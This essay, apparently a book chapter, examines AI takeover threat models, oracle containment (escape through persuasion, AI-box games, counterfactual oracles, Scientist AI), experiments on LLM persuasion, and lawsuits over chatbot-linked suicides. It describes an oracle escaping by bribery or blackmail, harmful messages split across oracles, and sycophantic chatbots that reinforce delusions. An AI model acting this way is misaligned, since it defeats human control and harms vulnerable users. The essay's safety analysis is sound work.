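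AI's dependence on human workers would also protect fewer people than it seems to. Cotra guessed that the AI systems of 2026 need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee agreed, though he had earlier said that a modern civilisation might need hundreds of millions. An AI that needed 80 million workers, about 1% of the world's population, would have a reason to keep those workers alive, but that need would not give it a reason to spare the other 99%.

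Lee's point about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never write down, is a partial answer. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. A virus would also kill the thousands of people in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs. An AI that wanted to go on existing would therefore have good reason to avoid indiscriminate mass killing. Cotra expects this protection to weaken, because companies can profit by training AI systems on that kind of knowledge.

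Even so, it deters only an attacker who cares whether the data centres survive. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus might not care, and an AI with short-term goals might not either. Grace mentions such goals as a reason for hope, since a system that cares only about the near future has little motive to take over the universe. But it would also have little motive to ensure that people survived to maintain its servers in the long term.

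### Robots in 2026

In 2023, Lee wrote that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and that people would have to repair the robots anyway. Cotra put production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands of units, but she and Lee agreed that these robots are not yet very useful.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the robots' hardware is adequate but their software is not, and the supplement also calls software the tighter limit. Lee thinks the hardware falls short too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force, which is harder for robots than dancing. If Cotra is right, one advance in software could make every existing humanoid much more useful within weeks, whereas on Lee's view the gains from better software will be limited until someone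 builds a better hand.

Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year, double production every year and never lose a robot. The total would pass 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. This is close to Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years between a good working prototype and a fleet of that size. If production quadrupled every year, the total would reach 100 million in less than eight years.

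Robots wear out, so at a steady rate of production, the number in working order is the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year, each lasting ten years, can maintain a fleet of 100,000. If the elbow motor in each robot fails after a week and nobody can fix it, the same factory can maintain only about 200. Lee therefore watches cost and repairs as closely as sales.

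His other evidence comes from simpler machines. Around 2020, he wrote that Starship seemed close to putting its delivery robots everywhere, since they already worked well at carrying lunch to people at four miles an hour. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly for years before they were reliable enough, and the company still needs years to expand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that getting any new technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for the first few dozen customers.

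Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He would shorten his estimate if the number of humanoid robots rose sharply, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. He still holds the physicalism he held in 2023. Apart from the forecast, the main change in his position is his concession about people with earpieces.

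Cotra and Lee also disagree about a way AI could avoid the slow work of building humanoid robots. Cotra considers a route in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work until it has tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some such method eventually, but he thinks it could take decades.

An attacker can also take over robots that other people have already bought. *AI 157 Burn the Boats* describes how Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller, used Claude to help work out how it communicated with DJI's servers and accidentally gained control of 7,000 of the machines. He reported the flaw, and it was fixed two days later. Vacuum cleaners can't run a power station, so the case doesn't contradict Lee's premise about what current robots can do. But it gives little reason to think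 that more capable robots would stay under their owners' control.

### What the argument supports

Lee's argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI acting for itself could wipe out humanity in the next few years. It gives weaker reason to doubt that one could take control, since an AI can rule people while still depending on them. It gives no reason to think that a text-only system is harmless, and Lee doesn't use it that way. He expects terrorists, criminals, foreign governments and bored teenagers to have AI systems that do exactly what they ask, and these users can take the physical actions that a text-only system can't.

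His best example supports the argument about who ends up with power, because Szilard never controlled the bomb. But the Manhattan Project is also evidence that words can lead to mass death without the writer touching any machinery. Szilard's contribution to getting the bomb built, at the start, was a letter. The president who received it was free to ignore it, and the thousands of people who built the bomb did so willingly.

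If the argument is right, the dangerous point also comes much later than most believers in the access claim think. An agent with passwords and a bank account has direct access in the sense that worries Smith, but it still depends on millions of people to keep it running. Lee draws the line for extinction at the point when machines can do those people's jobs. A factory making cheap, durable humanoids would bring that point closer even if every AI model were still confined to a chat window.

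## An AI that can only answer questions

Suppose an AI is far more capable than any person but has no robots, tools or internet connection. It can only answer the questions people type. Researchers call such a system an oracle, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is a good test of the claim that AI becomes dangerous only once it can act directly on the world. If the claim is true, an oracle should be safe however capable it is.

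In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) looked for a way to use a superintelligent AI before anyone knew how to give it good goals. They define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Under this definition, answering is a way of acting, much as it is in Russell and Norvig's textbook. They considered how to isolate the oracle physically, which questions would be safe to ask and whether it might manipulate the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

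### Talking its way out

The oldest worry is that an oracle would get somebody to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail among the possible methods. They also mention that an oracle could give answers that look harmless but eventually lead to its release. This would work even on people determined never to let it out.

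An oracle would try to escape only if it had a goal it could pursue better outside. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which escape brings the oracle the highest possible reward and at least one of its possible answers leads to escape. On those assumptions, any intelligent oracle would give that answer. Assuming the worst is a sensible way to test a safety design, just as engineers test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry, but it isn't evidence that a real system would try to escape.

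In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of an AI in a private online chat to try to show that a gatekeeper's resolve is not enough to keep one contained. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, he recalls a bet in which only the gatekeeper risked money. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out and won $20. Other people have played the game since.

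At least one person who expected to refuse gave in during these games, so "I would just say no" is not a safe assumption. The games show little else, because Yudkowsky did not publish the conversation, and nobody can tell what worked or whether it would have worked on a trained guard with more than $20 at stake. There were also too few games to give a useful success rate. Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Experiments that measure how far real models change people's opinions are better evidence about persuasion.

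### Answers that somebody uses

Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument doesn't depend on the AI manipulating people. Burying an AI's computers under several metres of concrete would make it harmless, but then it couldn't cure cancer either. If its owners instead let it talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology, she will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI can then act in the world through her.

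The usefulness dilemma is that an AI's answers are useful only if people act on them, and those actions let the AI affect the world. Even if Alice is sober, suspicious and impossible to bribe, she might be unable to tell a cancer drug from a compound that will poison people ten years later.

The first half of the dilemma is hard to dispute. The second half is also true, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw too strong a conclusion from it when they write that "you lose the safety in the process" of using the AI. Alice is a human check, and how much safety she provides depends on how well she can judge what she reads. She can't judge a new drug from its formula, but she could check some other valuable answers without trusting the oracle.

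### Answers a machine can check

Suppose Alice asks the oracle for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them may be beyond any ordinary computer, but a laptop can multiply the oracle's two numbers in a fraction of a second. If the product matches the original number and both factors pass a standard test for primes, Alice knows the answer is right without having to trust the oracle.

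Machine-checked proofs extend this to much of mathematics. Alice states a theorem in a formal language and the oracle supplies a proof. A program called a proof checker then verifies that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. Alice doesn't have to understand the proof or even read it.

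Alice is safer if she doesn't open the proof, because a long proof could contain a persuasive message to its reader. If only the checker reads the file, and it displays only "accepted" or "rejected", she receives a single bit of information. She then relies on the checker having no bug that the file could exploit. She also needs to have stated the right theorem, since a proof that a bridge will stand in a model without wind is little evidence that it will stand in wind.

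Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a similar restriction for other kinds of question. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its users already consider safe, and in the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no". The oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, because otherwise it could spread a harmful plan over several answers that are each harmless on their own.

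Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the users trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if they can't verify the first half before they ask for the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

Confirming that an answer is correct also doesn't make it harmless. A fast general method for factoring large numbers would be easy to verify and would break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. Most questions that people want a superintelligence to answer are harder to check than factoring. To find out whether a drug works, for example, somebody eventually has to give it to patients. A trial with twenty volunteers risks far less than selling the drug to millions of people, but it still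 means acting in the world on the oracle's choice of drug.

So the dilemma is weak for mathematics and strong for new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares add the practical objection that AI companies show no interest in building oracles. The companies train models on computers connected to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because this makes money. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a company that kept its AI in a box would lose to a more reckless one. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will rely on an oracle, but it doesn't affect whether an oracle would be safe.

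### Forecasts that come true because people read them

An oracle's answer can also change the thing it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly affect which roads people take.

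Machine learning usually treats the population that a model learns about as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the cases that result when people act on its predictions, and ℓ for a measure of its error. A model θ\* is at a stable point if it has the lowest average ℓ of all available models on the cases in D(θ\*). Retraining it on the data collected after its release would then leave it unchanged.

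More than one forecast can prove accurate once published. Suppose an oracle forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. If the published forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and 5% withdraw. If it is 30% or more, they panic and 90% withdraw. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would therefore both be exactly right, while a forecast of 40% would be wrong by 50 percentage points. Training for accuracy would discourage the oracle from forecasting 40%, but it would not favor 5% over 90%, even though publishing the 90% forecast would probably destroy the bank.

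Retraining the oracle wouldn't help. If it first forecast that 20% of depositors would withdraw, only 5% would, and retraining would change its forecast to 5%, where it would stay. If it first forecast 40%, its forecast would end up at 90%.

A different way of scoring might break the tie, but only by favouring whichever outcome is closer to unanimous, which is not a good reason to prefer it. Suppose the forecast is the probability that each depositor withdraws, and the score is the squared error averaged over depositors. A forecast *p* that comes true then has an error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 90%, so the calm forecast scores better. But if the two outcomes were 12% and 95%, the errors would be 0.1056 and 0.0475, and the forecast of a bank run would score better.

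Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model only slightly affect the population. The bank example doesn't meet the second condition, since raising the forecast from 29% to 30% raises withdrawals from 5% to 90%.

They also show that a stable model may not have the lowest error. In a simplified version of their example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody makes a forecast, and each percentage point by which a forecast exceeds 50% raises that chance by 0.1 points. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 instead of 0.2006), even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

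The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors raise the same concern on a larger scale in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They point out that an oracle maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might score better by making the world more predictable. As the coin example shows, a system could improve its accuracy this way without any ill will or interest in the outcome itself.

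Later work suggests that accuracy is even weaker evidence that a forecaster is harmless. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that a large class of common learning methods settles into a stable state however the population responds, provided the methods can choose between models at random. This prevents runaway feedback, but in these states the model's own influence on the data helps make its predictions look optimal in hindsight. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape events but whose forecasts no practical test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

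In the bank example, every depositor reads the forecast and is free to leave their money in the bank. But a depositor who expects 90% of the others to withdraw could lose their savings by waiting, so this freedom does little to protect them. The human check that matters is the publisher's decision, because keeping the forecast private could prevent the run. However, a publisher who looked only at the oracle's record of accuracy would have no reason to withhold the forecast.

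A run on one bank is an ordinary harm. A self-fulfilling forecast could in principle cause a catastrophe, for example if a forecast of a nuclear attack led the threatened country to strike first. But that assumes a government would start a war because of a forecast, which is a much stronger assumption than that nervous depositors would withdraw their money.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

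Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers. Suppose the system hides one answer in a hundred, chosen at random. Once the outcome is known, an automatic process compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The other 99 times, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the answer's accuracy score and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Any answer that people read gets zero reward, even one that would persuade them to release the oracle. The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees the forecast.

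They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. When people read it, the company made 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. If the network had been rewarded for published predictions instead, it could have predicted 10.5 for that company and been exactly right. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about what happens after people read its predictions, but it isn't rewarded for influencing the outcome.

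But the oracle can still influence the world without having a reason to. Suppose 8% of the bank's depositors would withdraw if nobody published a forecast. The oracle answers 8%, somebody publishes it, the public stays calm, and a harmless 5% withdraw. Now suppose there are already rumours about the bank, and 35% would withdraw without a published forecast. The oracle answers 35%, somebody publishes it, and 90% withdraw. The oracle's honest answer has caused a bank run, even though it had nothing to gain from one.

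*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should ideally be self-negating. A forecast that a dam will fail, for example, is most useful if it leads somebody to repair the dam. A counterfactual oracle suits such warnings because it predicts what will happen if nobody hears them. The paper also proposes a variant in which the hidden answers occur only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so its users don't have to throw away any real answers.

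The original design works only for questions that an automatic process can score. If users ask whether a medical treatment works, they will get a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question on those occasions. If the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Learning is also slow, because only hidden answers are scored. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, it takes about 100,000 questions to get a thousand scored answers.

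A deeper problem is that the guarantee depends on the oracle pursuing the reward its designers chose. Bengio and colleagues describe how training can instead produce a goal that leads to the right behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. An oracle with such a goal might accept a reward of zero in exchange for its release.

### Removing the goals instead of the access

Bengio and colleagues propose building a system with no goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to the system). An ordinary oracle has almost no affordances, but restricting it to answering questions doesn't change its intelligence or its goals.

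Bengio and colleagues' example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. Yet the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the condition, dictated a bestselling memoir by blinking one eye. Even a very narrow channel can carry a lot if somebody is willing to write it all down. They accept that an oracle affects the world through its users, and they rely on it having no goals to keep it safe.

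By learning to imitate what people write, language models may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote what they did. Its training data would record as a fact that somebody wrote X, and the system would treat the truth of X as one possible explanation, alongside the writer's motives. It could then estimate how likely X is to be true. It would learn from a fixed set of data, with no reward that depended on what people did with its answers, and keep no memory from one question to the next.

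Self-fulfilling forecasts are still a problem, and Bengio and colleagues borrow the counterfactual approach to deal with them. Users ask what would happen if somebody deleted the answer unread, and a second copy of the system then estimates whether releasing the answer would do harm. In the case of the bank with rumours, the second copy would keep the 35% forecast from reaching the public.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), handles the choice differently. A published forecast should match what the system expects to happen once people have read it. If several forecasts do, the software around the predictor chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, this rule would choose the 5% forecast over the 90% one.

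This makes the choice visible, which is a real improvement, but somebody still has to write the rule. Hardly anyone would object to a rule against causing bank runs, but election forecasts are harder. If predicting a win for either candidate would help that candidate win, there is no neutral rule for choosing between the two forecasts, and the best answer is probably to publish neither. The design lets the software withhold a forecast that would raise the risk of harm too much. But that only works if withholding the forecast is safe, which it wouldn't be for a flood warning.

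The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any group, and training multiplies that share by at most a hundred, the risk is at most one in ten thousand.

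The proof's conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. In their example, the harm occurs only if the predictor approves 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

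Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends entirely on mistakes being independent, and mistakes in neural networks often have a common cause. If one predictor in ten thousand had a blind spot for a certain kind of flattery, it might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share would be 10⁻⁴. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established a small *R* for any specific scenario, and that experiments could refute the claim but couldn't confirm it on their own.

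The announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the framework "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". For now, the framework is an argument about a design. The paper sets out what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't include a finished method.

Even a perfect Scientist AI could do harm through the people who used it. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could ask it what to do next to achieve some goal, report the result and ask again. The AI would have no goal of its own, but together with the user it would form an agent, and a simple program could replace the user. Bengio and colleagues rely on technical guardrails, security and law to address this danger, and the 2026 proof doesn't cover misuse.

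They also want to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the surrounding software permits the patch only if the risk is below a set limit. No person has to approve the decision, so the predictor has direct access by the definition used here, even though it only answers questions about risk. Its designers rely on its lack of goals to make that access safe. *AI Safety* proposes to supplement the predictor's assessments with other, partly independent controls.

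## Persuasion and emotional influence

Yudkowsky, playing the part of a boxed AI, used only typed messages to persuade a gatekeeper to release him. Language models can now try to persuade thousands of people at a time, and researchers can measure how well they do it.

Words alone can harm a reader in at least three ways. They can convince someone of something false, strengthen a delusion or a wish to die that the person already has, or lead the person to depend on a chatbot's company at the expense of relationships with other people. The evidence on persuasion comes mostly from experiments, while much of the evidence on delusions and suicide comes from lawsuits, which are a much weaker basis for general conclusions.

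In all three cases, the person who reads the AI's output is also the one who has to check it. Reading a faulty command doesn't impair a programmer's ability to judge it, but persuasive text can influence the judgement the reader would need to reject it.

### Opinions before and after a chat

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults how strongly they agreed with political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then talked to one of 19 language models, which in most cases had instructions to argue for one side of the issue, and answered again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The size of the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers afterwards.

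The persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points towards its side. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates as well as policies in experiments that *Nature* published in 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained after a month. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less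 than one point.

The effect was larger among people who started on the other side. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double figures, probably because most voters' opinions about psychedelics were less firm than their opinions about Trump.

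### Facts, true and false

Tailoring arguments to each person seems to add little to AI's persuasiveness, although many people expected AI to persuade this way. In the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction, but the British experiments, which were very large, did find one.

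Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But how developers trained a model afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A group can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission or budget.

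The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to question them sympathetically did worse than this basic instruction.

Many of the extra facts were wrong. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved people by an estimated 16 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

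The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run short of true ones.

Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts, but the models still made false claims. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries where the researchers ran election experiments.

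Changing somebody's mind isn't always harmful. In other trials, chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The worry is that the same method can also persuade people of false claims, and that a reader who could have checked one doubtful claim is unlikely to check 25.

### From opinions to signatures and money

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did rather than their survey answers, which take almost no effort to give. They had 14,779 British adults talk to a model for about seven minutes. Some of the models argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and the rest discussed something neutral. Participants who wanted to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations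 raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's minds, but it raised signing by only 16 points, the smallest increase of eight techniques. A mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals and help planning when to act, raised it by almost 24. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

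A chatbot can therefore affect what people do without changing their opinions, by encouraging something they were already inclined to do. An experiment that measured only changes of opinion would miss this kind of influence. Signing a petition is very different from suicide, however, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to both.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. Neither the models nor the human persuaders knew the people they were trying to persuade, and the researchers didn't tell those people whether they were talking to a human. The models moved opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters reached 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

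Much of the models' advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write at the debaters' speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. This is some reassurance, at least about these models, for anyone who fears that a clever enough AI could find a few words that nobody can resist.

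In the final experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

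### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in all these experiments were paid to talk with a model that tried to persuade them. At home, they could close the window or ask about something else. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks.

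After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They told it to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users kept using the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

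Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts would have been 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation.

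The hidden arguments had little effect partly because few people saw many of them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Exposure was this low even though the researchers chose a subject that comes up naturally when people discuss jobs and money, paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and added prompts about the economy when too few openings arose.

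But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Each passing mention averaged around 50 words, and four of those over two months probably have less influence than ten minutes on one subject. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it.

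A less cautious company could make its chatbot push a view harder, or train a model specifically to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. Velez and colleagues also point out that small effects can matter in a close election. Even so, their experiment is a good reason not to multiply the laboratory results by the number of chatbot users. Those results measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins, and most chatbot conversations are about something else.

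### Whether persuasion needs a friend or a face

Lee's case against an AI takeover assumes that an AI would struggle to recruit helpers because it has no old friends and can't meet anyone in person. The experiments contradict the strongest version of this assumption. Strangers changed their minds, signed petitions and gave away money after a few minutes of typing.

Friendship and physical presence may still make a difference. The fundraisers normally talk to people face to face, but in the experiment they had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text. They might have done better in person. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, though they also cite research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text.

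The more serious difficulty for a rogue AI is keeping people persuaded. Lee was thinking of helpers who would work in secret for months, which is much more to ask of someone than giving 21 pence to a children's charity. If most of the effect of a conversation disappears within months, an AI would have to keep talking to its helpers. No experiment has tested whether that would be enough to keep them helping.

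An AI could at least have the opportunity to make friends, since many people already talk to a chatbot every day. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to achieve much. In the American experiment, users' trust in the chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the first month, and those who trusted it weren't clearly easier to persuade. But they were using a new chatbot for paid tasks. Some of the people who campaigned for the return of GPT-4o had come to think of it as a friend, so an AI may be able to make friends even if it starts with none.

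### When the user raises the subject

Hidden political persuasion is weak partly because most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. But someone in despair may bring up their despair unprompted and return to it every night, and the chatbot can persuade them without being instructed to.

Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio. A sympathetic reply might ask what the messages say. The model then bases its next reply partly on his answer, and a reply that fits the conversation will tend to treat the messages as real. After a few hundred exchanges, most of the model's input may be a detailed story about the neighbours, half of it written by the model. A friend would probably have become worried by then, or at least ended the conversation for the night.

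Training can make this worse. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them, so models can learn to flatter and agree, a tendency known as sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Companies also train chatbots to challenge delusions and suggest crisis lines, but in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where vulnerable people most need them.

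In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many showed signs of distress in a given week:

- About 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

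These are the company's own estimates, and rare events are hard to count. If software identified everyone in the first group but also mistakenly flagged one in a thousand other users, 40% of the people it flagged would not belong to that group.

The figures also don't mean that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide each year, so many users would have had such thoughts anyway. Some may have opened the chat for help and received it.

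Dependence is easier to study than suicide, because it is more common and researchers can ask people about it. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less with other people. But the participants chose how long to use it, so the chatbot may have made some people lonely while others used it because they already were.

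### What the lawsuits allege

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She alleged that the product's design drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with one of them. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no finding about what caused her son's death.

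Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and do something harmful in the next.

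Many others have since sued. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, including one by Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Habib says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Habib found 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions.

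Some of the cases concern delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that he told ChatGPT about his delusions, and that it drew him further into them and encouraged the attempt.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

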